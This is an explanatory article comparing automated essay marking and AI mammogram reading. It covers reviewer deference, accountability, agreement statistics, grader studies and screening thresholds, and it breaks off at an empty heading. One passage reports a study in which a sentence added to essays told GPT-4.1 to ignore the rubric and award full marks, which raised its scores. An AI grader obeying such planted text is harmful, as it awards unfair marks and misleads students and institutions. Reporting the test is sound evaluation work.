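# Automated marking and AI reading of medical images: who is accountable when people defer to software

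## Marking and image reading before and after software

In automated marking, software scores students' work. In AI reading of medical images, software looks for signs of disease in X-rays, mammograms and other scans, or classifies them. In both fields a person is usually still in charge of the result, at least formally. A teacher or examiner confirms the mark, and a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans) signs the report. Anyone who sees the software's output and can change the result is a reviewer. A reviewer who adopts that output instead of using their own judgement defers to the software, whether or not it is right. Deference is often harmless because the software is often right, but when a wrong mark or a missed tumour gets past a reviewer who could have caught it, somebody has to answer for the error.

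Examiners and radiologists had ways of checking each other long before software arrived, and most current systems slot into those older checks.

### Marking an exam script

England's school exams are a well-documented case. Students take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18. Exam boards set the papers and hire the examiners. For summer 2025, the regulator, Ofqual (2025), counted more than 17 million scripts from 1.3 million students, around 73,000 examiner contracts and about 6.5 million results.

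Examiners work from a mark scheme, which sets out what earns marks. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), examiners do not know whose work they are marking or which school it came from, and they must first show that they can mark a sample of real answers to the required standard. Exam boards typically split each script by question (Ofqual, *How GCSE and A level grading works*, 2025), so one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question.

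During marking, most boards run a hidden test called seeding. Senior examiners agree marks for a selection of answers in advance, and the board mixes these "seeds" into each examiner's queue. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira put the typical seeding rate at about 5% in *Marking consistency metrics*. If an examiner strays too far from the agreed marks, the board can stop them marking, retrain them and recheck their earlier work. For longer answers, some boards also use blind double marking on a sample, where two examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's mark. Some boards then award the higher mark unless the gap is too wide, while others always use the senior examiner's mark.

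Teachers mark their own students' coursework. In a process called moderation, the board then checks a sample and adjusts the school's marks if they are too strict or too generous.

After results day, a school can ask the exam board for a review of marking. A second examiner checks the original mark but may change it only to correct a "Marking Error", which Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* defines as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded" on the evidence and the mark scheme. The guidance explains that two trained examiners will often give the same answer different marks without either making a mistake, and that replacing one reasonable mark with another would favour the students who ask for a review. A school that is still unhappy can appeal, and after that can ask the regulator to check whether the board followed its procedures. Ofqual's *What to do if you think there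 is a mistake* (2026) warns that marks can go down as well as up. In summer 2025, schools challenged 4.6% of all grades and boards changed 1.1%, or about a quarter of those challenged, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025).

### Reading a scan

A radiologist examines the images, compares them with any earlier ones, and writes a report. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe that report as the primary record of what the images showed, how the radiologist interpreted them and what should happen next. The doctor who ordered the scan acts on the report. In ordinary hospital work, one radiologist usually reads the images, and nobody routinely reads them again.

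Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so nearly all the images are normal and the few cancers can be subtle. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that two people read every mammogram and, if they disagree, either reach a consensus or pass the case to an arbiter. They also suggest that each reader take between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. The same article reports that in the British programme, which handles more than 2 million examinations a year, the second reader can look up the first reader's opinion in the reporting systems, so the second reading is not always blind.

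In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read the images independently. Each gives each breast a score from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both give 1, the result is negative. If either gives 2 or more, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the case. A third radiologist joins if they cannot agree. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women through this process. The programme recalled 4.1% of them and found 3,024 cancers. In 697 (23%) of these cancers, one of the two radiologists had scored the images as normal.

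Sweden uses a plain yes or no instead of the five-point score. *VAI-B*, an account of a Swedish platform for testing breast-imaging software, describes the same rule: if either radiologist flags a case, the radiologists discuss it. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, reviewed two years of disagreements at one screening unit in Northern Ireland. Of 815 women on whom the readers had disagreed, the unit recalled 312, and 40 of them had cancer. With a single reader, each of those 40 diagnoses could have depended on which reader saw the images.

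### What the two tasks share

Both jobs ask trained people to apply judgement to a very large number of cases, and in both, competent people disagree. Rhead and colleagues used seeding data from the 2017 exams to estimate how often a student gets the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability ran from 0.96 for one mathematics qualification down to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. (That is a strict test. It treats a single mark as correct where several may be defensible, and the chance of landing within one grade was above 0.95 in every qualification.)

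A biopsy or the passage of time will usually settle whether a woman has breast cancer, but only the judgement of examiners can settle whether an essay deserved 14 or 16. Medical researchers can therefore count missed cancers, while education researchers mostly have to count disagreements between markers, except on tests with an answer key.

Errors in both fields can go unnoticed for a long time. The clearest medical example is the interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between one screening round and the next, usually after a negative result. Martiniussen and colleagues counted 911 such cancers. Both radiologists had scored 735 of them as normal, and a consensus discussion had dismissed another 117. Many of these readings were not mistakes, since some tumours grow quickly or do not show up on the images. In earlier studies that the team cites, radiologists who knew about the cancer could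 see it on the previous mammogram in 20–25% of cases.

Marking errors can also be discovered late. IELTS is an English-language test that universities and immigration authorities rely on, and parts of it are marked automatically. According to IELTS, 63,216 of the nearly 7.8 million tests processed between August 2023 and September 2025 later needed a corrected result. Other errors are never found. An article in Tes, a magazine for teachers, points out that nobody knows how many of the 95.4% of English grades that went unchallenged in 2025 contain an error, because nobody checked them. The error rate among challenged grades is a poor guide to the rest because schools choose which grades to challenge. The GCSE grade they challenged most often was a 3, just below the 4 that many courses and employers ask for.

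### Four positions for software

Software can have four roles in marking and image reading, and what a reviewer can do about a wrong output depends heavily on the role.

A radiologist opens a mammogram and finds a box already drawn around a suspicious patch. Hartsock and colleagues describe such boxes as the usual output of detection software. A teacher opens an essay and finds a suggested score next to it. Both see the software's output before they have finished forming their own view.

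When the software is used second, the radiologist records an opinion, then sees the software's reading and may reconsider. An exam board could similarly compare each examiner's mark with a computer's and send scripts with large gaps between the two to a senior examiner. This would be a form of quality assurance of human marking, a use of AI that the regulator Ofqual calls promising in *Using AI in marking* (2026). Ofqual also holds that AI as the sole marker does not comply with its current rules.

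Software can take the place of one of two readers. Massachusetts scores every grade 10 English essay in its state tests twice, once by computer and once by a person, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. The equivalent in breast screening is for one radiologist and one program to read each mammogram, with another radiologist settling disagreements. The European guideline group considered a similar arrangement, in which a single radiologist with AI support replaces two radiologists, and suggests not using it. The group does suggest AI support for screening programmes that keep both radiologists. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low on both questions.

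Software can release some results without a person checking them. In Massachusetts, a computer gives the first score to essays from grades 3 to 8, and people re-score 10% of them. People also score any essay the program cannot handle, but most of the rest carry a score that no human has checked. In breast screening, a program might give every mammogram a suspicion score, and the clinic would send a normal result to women whose scores fall below a cut-off, without a radiologist looking at the images. The rule that decides which cases go to a person is called routing.

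One organisation can use more than one of these arrangements, as Massachusetts does in different grades. They also differ in how much room they leave for deference. A teacher who sees a suggested score beside each essay can defer to it every time. A human scorer who works separately from the computer has nothing to defer to until the two scores disagree and somebody has to choose between them. When software releases a case alone, nobody reviews it, and the decision that matters is somebody's earlier one about the routing rule.

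### Right and wrong outputs

Suppose a program reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer. The numbers are invented.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the case | 8 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 107 |
| Program does not flag it | 2 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A false negative is a diseased case that the program fails to flag, and a false positive is a healthy case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears, here 891 out of 990, or 90%. The chance that a flagged woman has cancer is much lower than either figure, at 8 in 107, or about 7%, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer.

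Most such programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the operating threshold, the score above which the program flags a case. In this example, a lower threshold might catch a ninth cancer but also flag another hundred healthy women. The same terms work in marking for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a script needs a second look. They do not suit an essay mark out of 40, so researchers instead measure how closely two markers agree.

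These terms describe the program, and two more describe errors made by the person using it. An omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. A radiologist might pass over one of the two unflagged cancers because there is no box around it, or a teacher might leave a factual mistake in an essay uncorrected because the program had not highlighted it. A commission error is making a wrong judgement because the software suggested it. The radiologist might recall one of the 99 healthy women when he or she would otherwise have cleared her, or the teacher might give 12 to an essay worth 16 because 12 was already on the screen.

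Under both definitions, an error counts only if the person made it because of the software. A radiologist who would have missed the tumour anyway has not made an omission error in this sense. A single case file will rarely show whether the software caused the error, so researchers have to compare how people judge the same kind of case with and without the software.

### Accountability, liability and blame

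When an error gets through, people who ask who is responsible may mean any of three things. Accountability is having to explain the result and put it right. Legal liability is having to pay compensation or a penalty. Moral blame is the judgement that somebody behaved badly. All three often fall on the same person, but they can fall on different people.

Some of the Norwegian radiologists scored a cancer as normal. If the second reader had missed it too, the woman could fairly expect an explanation and prompt treatment. That would not mean either radiologist had been careless, because one of two competent readers often misses a cancer that the other sees. Whether anyone owed compensation would depend on the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent professional would have done. Conversely, a teacher who accepts thirty suggested scores without opening an essay has behaved badly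 even if all thirty are right, though there is then nothing to correct and nobody to compensate.

Organisations can carry the first two even where no individual obviously deserves the third. The exam board WJEC failed to adjust teachers' coursework marks for one qualification, so 847 students received grades that were too low and 680 received grades that were too high. It corrected the low grades and let the other students keep theirs, and Ofqual announced a fine of £175,000. An institution can answer for an error like this without any software being involved. Software was involved in the IELTS case. FE Week's *Cambridge fined 875k for automated test blunder* reports that two technical faults led the system to mark correct answers as wrong and some incorrect ones as right. IELTS apologised and accepted responsibility, and Ofqual fined Cambridge English £875,000, according to The PIE News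 (2026). An Ofqual director attributed the episode to "systemic failures over a long period".

Deference affects accountability most directly, because people need reasons to explain a result. Ofqual's guidance on appeals says that the person deciding an appeal may ask a senior examiner for a report but must scrutinise it, since accepting it uncritically would amount to handing the examiner the decision. A teacher who accepts a program's score without reading the essay is in much the same position, except that a senior examiner can answer questions about the report. Ofqual points out that the explanation for an AI-generated mark may be unreliable or may not exist, so a teacher who never formed a view of the essay has little to tell a student who asks about the mark.

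## How software marks student work and how its scores reach students

The kind of program that marks an essay partly determines how fully anyone can explain the mark. Some programs measure features of the writing, some learn from essays that people have already marked, and some follow written instructions. Every score then passes through several more steps before it becomes a student's result.

### Ways to produce a score

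Ellis Page, an American education researcher, launched Project Essay Grade, an early essay-marking program, in 1966. It was a feature-based engine, a program that measures things that tend to go with high marks, such as essay length, and uses a statistical formula to turn the measurements into a score. Early engines were consistent, but as Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, they mostly captured surface features and did poorly on argument and evidence.

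The same team built a modern version for Estonian school essays. It measured 108 features, including the variety of the vocabulary, average word length and the number of corrections a grammar checker would make. For each of the five criteria (out of nine) that concern language and layout, the team fitted a formula that predicted the assessors' marks from the relevant features. The best formula for punctuation used three features, which measured how often punctuation was missing, unnecessary or wrong. A student who asks about a low punctuation score can at least find out what the program counted. The team did not try this method on argumentation or the use of sources.

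A trained text model learns from the wording of essays. Its developers supply essays that people have already marked, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its scores are as close as possible to those marks. Because nobody has to choose which features to measure, the model can pick up subtler patterns, but it is also harder to tell what a particular score is based on.

Feature-based engines and trained text models both need many examples marked by people. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), trained scorers first mark thousands of essays for the state's automated system to learn from, and the state then tests the system on more essays that people have scored. A system built this way also learns any bad habits its markers share.

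A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can mark an essay without any marked examples. The user gives it a prompt containing the task, the rubric (the description of what earns each score) and the essay, and the model returns a score, usually with a reason. Karjus and colleagues sent each essay to the model nine times, once per criterion, so that the score for spelling could not influence the score for argument. They instructed the model to give its reasoning before the score.

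Since the essay is part of the prompt, a student can add instructions to it for the model. Karjus and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to 100 essays that told the model to ignore the rubric and award full marks. The scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The prompt had no protection against such instructions. A person reading the essay would probably have noticed the added sentence, but nobody would if only software read it.

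### From the exam room to the result

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) uses Automated Text Scoring, one of the best-documented systems in live use, to mark its national writing test for school students. According to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*, the authority created the model in 2024, trialled it on tests from September 2025 and used it to mark the test in May 2026. NZQA wanted to return results faster, and in 2025 automated scoring and other changes delivered them 3.5 to 4.5 weeks earlier.

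Students write two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. Because the lengths differ, each piece has its own model. Both models give a score from 0 to 4 on each of four criteria: Accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), Content, Language and Structure. Two outside reviews describe the process, one by Jessie Dong and Charles Darr of the New Zealand Council for Educational Research and one by the technology consultancy ClearPoint. Put together, Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, and ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) give roughly this sequence:

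1. NZQA retrains the models before each major round of tests, using scripts that people have marked. Middling scripts are very common, so in one retraining it used only 30% of those, against 80% of the scripts with high or low scores.
2. Four approvers test each new version by hand before it goes into use.
3. Staff download the students' answers from an outside supplier and clean up the files.
4. The models score every criterion to two decimal places. A language model also flags answers that look off topic or need a person's attention for some other reason.
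5. People mark about 30% of the scripts, mainly those that the software flags and those close to the pass mark.
6. Staff check the results before the system passes them on. The student's result is either Achieved or Not Achieved.

Mistakes can enter at steps that don't involve judging writing. ClearPoint warned that cleaning the files by hand could alter students' answers and make it less clear where the supplier's responsibility ended and NZQA's began. It also found no way to run an earlier version of a model. NZQA might therefore struggle to show how the software had produced a mark if a student questioned it after the next retraining.

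The mark also depends on whether scores are rounded before or after they are added. If a model gives a piece 2.45 on all four criteria, rounding each score to 2 first gives a total of 8, while adding first gives 9.8, which rounds to 10.

### Measuring agreement between two markers

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays to which the program and the human marker gave the same score. It treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, and it can be high just because nearly every essay gets the same score. Researchers therefore usually add quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large differences more than small ones and corrects for matches expected by chance.

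$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays the marker gave score $i$ and the program gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, which equals the number of essays the marker gave $i$ times the number the program gave $j$, divided by the total number of essays. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

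Take ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3, with invented marks:

| | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Marker gives 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Marker gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |

The two agree on seven essays and differ by one point on the other three, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is the sum of every cell's contribution. The top right cell would hold 2 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.4 essays by chance, and a two-point difference squared is 4, so it contributes 1.6. The cells add up to 7, so QWK is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

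Suppose the program gives the under-marked essay in the bottom row a 1 instead of a 2. Exact agreement is still 70%, but the numerator rises to 6 and the denominator to 8, so QWK drops to 0.25. A program that gave all ten essays a 2, regardless of their content, would match the marker on 60% of them and have a QWK of 0.

### What the New Zealand figures hide

Dong and Darr compared the models with human markers on 32,406 answers from the first round of 2026. The markers had not seen the software's scores.

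| | Each criterion (0–4) | Total for one piece (0–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 79.6% | 40.1% |
| Within one point | 99.8% | 84.5% |
| QWK | 0.763 | 0.872 |

NZQA picked these answers for human marking because the software was unsure of them, their scores were very low or very high, or they were close to the pass mark, so they were not a random sample. Dong and Darr warn against reading the figures as estimates for all scripts. Agreement might well be better on the easier scripts, but nobody can tell from this sample. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts in future.

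Exact agreement halves between the first column and the second because small misses add up. If a model has a 79.6% chance of matching the marker on each of four criteria, and the chances are independent, it will match on all four about 40% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because misses can cancel out or cluster. QWK still rises because it measures misses relative to the spread of the marks. Totals vary a lot between students, so a miss of one mark has little effect on QWK, though it can decide the result of a student who is one mark from passing.

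A model can also agree with markers at a high rate and still perform poorly on the best work. On one of the four questions, the markers gave 6,687 of 8,686 answers a 3 for Structure. A program that gave every answer a 3 would have matched them 77% of the time, and the model matched them 83% of the time. The model gave a 4 to only 392 of the 1,044 answers that the markers had given a 4.

The software's separate scores for Content, Language and Structure give students less information than they appear to. When people marked, the correlation between any two of these criteria was 0.61 to 0.63, where 1 would mean that both put the students in exactly the same order. The correlations were 0.90 to 0.93 for the model's rounded scores and 0.79 to 0.90 for its unrounded scores, so rounding explains only part of the difference. A student with strong ideas and a muddled structure is therefore more likely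 to get similar scores for both from the software than from a person. Accuracy was less closely correlated with the other criteria, and it was also the criterion on which the model agreed least with the markers, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, a measure of agreement) of 0.645 to 0.705.

On average, the model scored work slightly low, by 0.07 of a point per criterion and 0.29 of a point on the total. Only 254 of 129,624 comparisons differed by two points or more.

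Dong and Darr found no substantial difference between groups of students in how well the model agreed with human markers. The model matched the markers exactly on 80.7% of scores for Māori students, 79.1% for other students, and 79.6% for both Pacific and non-Pacific students. However, human markers gave Pacific students lower average scores than other students on all four questions, by 0.07 to 0.12 of a point, and the model widened the gap each time, to between 0.10 and 0.16. It also slightly widened the gap between students facing more and fewer socioeconomic barriers. None of these changes exceeded 0.06 of a point, and they would matter mainly near the pass mark. Comparing the model with human markers cannot reveal any unfairness they share.

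### How well general language models mark

Results for general language models vary far more than New Zealand's. Some of the best evidence on essays comes from a project led by the University of Cambridge, which compared AI and human marks on psychology essays from three British universities. The university's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that the models matched the human degree class, such as a First or a 2:1, only about half the time. Durham University's *Using AI for marking* gives the match rates as 63% for Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan.

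The fullest press account is in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. According to 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, the team tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 essays from 87 assignments. The models pulled marks towards the middle, typically taking a few points off an essay worth 75 (a First) and adding a few to one worth 50. Longer essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences tended to score higher. When the team gave a model the same essay again at a different time, the mark barely changed, but consistent marks can still be wrong.

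In a smaller study, Smith, Shore and Francis, with colleagues at Cardiff University, had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four different prompts. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that the AI marks were typically higher on average than the human ones. The university concluded in *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) that AI cannot replace human markers.

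Karjus and colleagues studied 781 grade 9 essays and 764 grade 12 essays from trial exams taken by two full year groups in Estonia. Two assessors had marked each essay. The researchers set the bottom of each essay's range by adding up the lower of the two marks on every criterion, and the top by adding up the higher. Depending on the model, between 46% and 68% of its total marks fell inside that range in grade 9, and between 36% and 55% in grade 12. The paper's conclusion that scores always stayed within the human range does not fit these figures. The models were also older, from 2024 and 2025. The feature-based formulas did as well as the models or better on the language criteria, especially punctuation, spelling and layout, although they had the advantage that they could predict half marks.

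Handwriting is harder, but newer models can handle much of it. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to mark a university computer graphics exam that students in Saudi Arabia had handwritten in a mix of Arabic and English. The model marked 60 papers in about 45 minutes. On 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked blind, the model ranked the students in nearly the same order as he did (a correlation of 0.97), but its marks out of 20 were on average 0.68 higher. On another 15 papers, its marks were 1.18 higher. AlGhamdi was the only human marker, and he calculated these figures after correcting eleven of his own grades and seven of the AI's, so the original disagreement may have been larger.

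The AI marked some questions less reliably than the averages suggest. It agreed with AlGhamdi on 99 of 100 multiple-choice answers but on only 11 of 20 drawings. When it marked another set of 15 drawings twice, a week apart, it gave the same score to only five of them. On a question where students had to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screen refresh rates, the AI tended to give marks to students who had defined the right terms, even if they had not dealt with the advice.

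*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, November 2026) compared marks from seven current models with teaching assistants' marks for data science projects by third-year students at a university. All seven models marked more harshly than the assistants. On a 100-point scale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave 48.1 points less on average and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 41.2 less. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, was only 6.3 points below the assistants, but its ranking of the projects agreed least with theirs.

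The models marked harshly but were not good at catching mistakes. Alexander took a high-scoring project written by AI, made seven copies, planted a different fault in each and had the models mark them. A false headline finding lowered the average mark from 95% to 92%, and removing part of the analysis while still claiming to have done it lowered the mark to 90%. Only made-up data had a large effect. Six models gave that copy zero, as the rubric required, but Haiku 4.5 gave it full marks.

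### Why the bias changes direction

The table shows how far the average AI mark was above or below the average human mark.

| Work marked | Model | Difference | Share of maximum mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 9 essays (Karjus and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.66 of 27 | −14% |
| Grade 9 essays | Gemini 2 Flash | −1.11 of 27 | −4% |
| Grade 9 essays | GPT-4.1 | +1.71 of 27 | +6% |
| Grade 12 essays | Gemini 2 Flash | +1.73 of 27 | +6% |
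| Grade 12 essays | GPT-4.1 | +4.68 of 27 | +17% |
| Handwritten exam (AlGhamdi) | Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.68 of 20 | +3% |
| Data science projects (Alexander) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 of 100 | −6% |
| Data science projects | Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 of 100 | −41% |
| Data science projects | GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 of 100 | −48% |

Much of this variation probably arises because rubrics rarely specify how strict to be. Estonian assessors, for example, have to decide whether a title is "captivating" and whether the arguments are "clear". A trained model learns how strict local markers are from thousands of their marks, which would explain why New Zealand's average was so close to the markers'. Without those marks, a general model applies whatever standard it acquired in training, which differs between models.

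The same model can be harsh on one group and generous to another. Gemini 2 Flash marked below the Estonian assessors in grade 9 and above them in grade 12, where the assessors expected more abstract thinking and richer language. The model's standard apparently rose less than theirs. The tendency towards middling marks that the Cambridge team found would also have this effect, because it makes a model look harsh on a strong class and lenient on a weak one.

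The instructions given to a model can also change its marks. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six models mark the same university mathematics exam, first with a strict prompt and then with one that was more generous about partly correct reasoning. The generous prompt brought every model closer to the human marks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error on the total fell from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation with the human marks fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so it ranked the students less accurately. The researchers wrote the generous prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh, and tested it on only 28 papers from the same exam, so it might not suit other exams. In Estonia, telling GPT-4.1 to be less lenient with grade 12 essays made little difference, reducing its average excess from 4.68 points to 4.27.

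The work a model has already marked can affect the next mark it gives. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had the model Grok mark 50 students' reports separately, and then one after another in a single conversation. The marks shifted significantly when the earlier reports stayed in the conversation, and a student's ranking depended partly on the order in which the reports were marked. The researchers recommend starting a new session for each batch.

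The people who set the benchmark also differ. A teaching assistant may mark beginners more generously than the rubric strictly allows, which may explain some of the 48-point gap in Alexander's study.

A school therefore cannot apply a correction from one study to its own exam. Adding 41 points to every mark from Claude Opus 5.5 would have fixed the average in Alexander's study but left the students in the same imperfect order, and some of the other models in the table would need points subtracted. To find out how a model marks a particular exam, a school has to have people mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the AI's scores, and repeat this when the model, the prompt or the questions change.

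### Who uses automated marking now

In New Zealand, only the software scores the writing in about 70% of scripts. People mark the remaining 30% or so without seeing the software's scores. In the trial in late 2025, NZQA used the new model only to check marks produced by other means.

Massachusetts uses automated scoring only for essays in English language arts, which it scores for the development of ideas and for standard English. Depending on the grade, it uses computer-only or paired scoring. People still score all shorter written answers, including those in mathematics and science. Texas and New Jersey also use automated scoring in their state tests, and Singapore has a marking tool called Markly.

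Commercial tests have gone further. Karjus and colleagues describe the scoring of PTE Academic, an English test for people who want to study abroad, as fully automated. Estonia, which is more cautious, plans to move its grade 9 exam onto computers in 2027, and Karjus's team suggests that one person and one program could mark each essay, with a second person settling large disagreements. The Cambridge-led team would leave the final mark to a person and use AI as a second check, for instance to flag essays where its mark is far from the human one.

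Individual teachers can now set up automated marking themselves. At AlGhamdi's university, the AI marked first and the lecturer reviewed every grade before it counted. Students could opt out of AI marking and have their papers marked by hand. Those who took part could have the lecturer re-mark their papers without giving a reason. The lecturer saw the AI's proposed mark from the start, whereas New Zealand's human markers have to reach their own.

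## How AI reads medical images and what the doctor is shown

Like an essay-marking program, image-reading software turns its input into a score, but its developers have the advantage of being able to train it on cases where a biopsy has settled the answer. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, tested Transpara, a mammogram reader made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. According to the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, ScreenPoint developed Transpara with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, which included more than 10,000 cancers. Some of the training examples came from earlier mammograms on which radiologists had missed a visible tumour, so the software can learn to spot some of what people overlook.

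### From the image to the screen

Most image readers are convolutional neural networks. Hartsock and colleagues explain that these scan an image with small filters that pick up local patterns such as edges, shapes and textures. Transpara has one module for calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) and another for soft-tissue lesions. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how the software combines their findings into suspicious regions, scores each region, and bases the examination's overall score on the most suspicious one.

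In the version used in MASAI, a region could score from 1 to 98 and an examination from 1 to 10. ScreenPoint calibrates the examination scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. A 10 therefore puts a mammogram in the most suspicious tenth or so, and most women who get one do not have cancer. In the trial's first report, there was about one cancer for every 14 examinations that scored 10.

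A score has no effect until somebody sets an operating threshold, and MASAI had several. One determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. Others limited the software's marks, which were available only for examinations that scored 8 or more, and only around regions that scored above 42. The researchers restricted the marks because too many might distract the radiologists or cause false alarms. A mammogram without marks could therefore still contain a region that the software had scored as mildly suspicious.

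*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the trial's second report, shows one woman's scan. The software gave the examination a score of 10. The radiologists read the images without marks, then switched the marks on, and a red circle appeared around a small mass. They recalled the woman, and doctors diagnosed a 5 mm invasive cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes.

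Other programs classify a finding, for example as benign or malignant, or colour the image as a heat map, with the brightest colours over the areas that contributed most to the score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for head scans that highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. In ultrasound, the output is often a measurement, such as the size of a fetus. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) warns that a wrong measurement is dangerous because it usually looks plausible, and advises the operator to check that the software measured between the right points.

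The form of the output affects how easily a radiologist can check it. A circle shows the radiologist where to look. A bare probability leaves the radiologist to work out what in the image led to it, and the radiologist may not realize that a low position in a queue reflects the software's assessment.

### What moving the threshold does

Lång and colleagues' first report covers about 40,000 women in the AI group. Its figures show what would happen if a clinic flagged mammograms at different thresholds of Transpara's score. The last two columns are calculated from the report.

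| Threshold | Flagged | Cancers among them | Flagged, no cancer found | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% or so (9.8 and above) | 490 | 136 | 354 | 108 |
| Score of 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 2,667 | 36 |
| Score of 8 or more | 9,226 | 238 | 8,988 | 6 |

Moving from the first row to the second catches another 72 cancers, with about 32 extra false alarms for each. The next step catches 30 more, with about 211 extra false alarms for each.

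The threshold also changes the reviewer's job. In the top row, more than a quarter of the flags are right, but the radiologist has to find 108 cancers without help from the software. A radiologist who relaxes when there is no flag will make omission errors. In the bottom row, few cancers go unflagged, but only one flag in 39 is right, so the radiologist's main task is to dismiss thousands of false alarms without also dismissing any of the 238 cancers.

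These counts somewhat overstate how well the software detects cancer. They include only cancers found at screening, where the radiologists could see the scores and gave a second reading to mammograms that scored 10. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, are a harder test. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version in which 87–90% of screen-detected cancers scored 10, compared with only 45% of interval cancers.

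The share of examinations that reach the same threshold can also differ between screening programmes. In the full MASAI trial, 7.2% of examinations scored 10. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports 10.6% at an Australian screening service. All the Australian women were having their first screening mammogram, which may explain part of the difference. A clinic with the Australian rate that had planned its staffing on the MASAI figure would have had nearly 50% more second readings than it expected.

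### Marks and worklists

Marking the image leaves the most to the doctor, who still reads the whole scan and writes the report. It is also the oldest of these uses. Companies have sold marking software for mammograms since the early 2000s, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software. The early programs marked a region without judging how suspicious it was, and produced too many false alarms. Lång and colleagues conclude that using these programs in screening could not be justified. Most current breast products also grade how suspicious a region is.

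In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a DeepHealth program that finds and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Elnaeem notes that the FDA's list of authorised AI medical devices passed 1,400 entries by the end of 2025, with radiology the largest group. The list covers devices that companies are allowed to sell, and hospitals may use far fewer of them.

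Triage software changes the order in which doctors read scans, for example by moving a scan with a suspected brain bleed up the worklist. A doctor still reads every scan, so the usual harm from a missed case is delay. However, a radiologist who knows how the list works may expect the scans at the bottom to be normal. The FDA first authorised triage software for suspected strokes in 2018. In September 2026, it gave a Breakthrough Device designation to a newer tool that flags chest X-rays for lung collapse and for air that has leaked into the middle of the chest (Hall, 2026, *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software*). That designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA and a faster review, but not permission to sell the product.

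### Replacing the second reader

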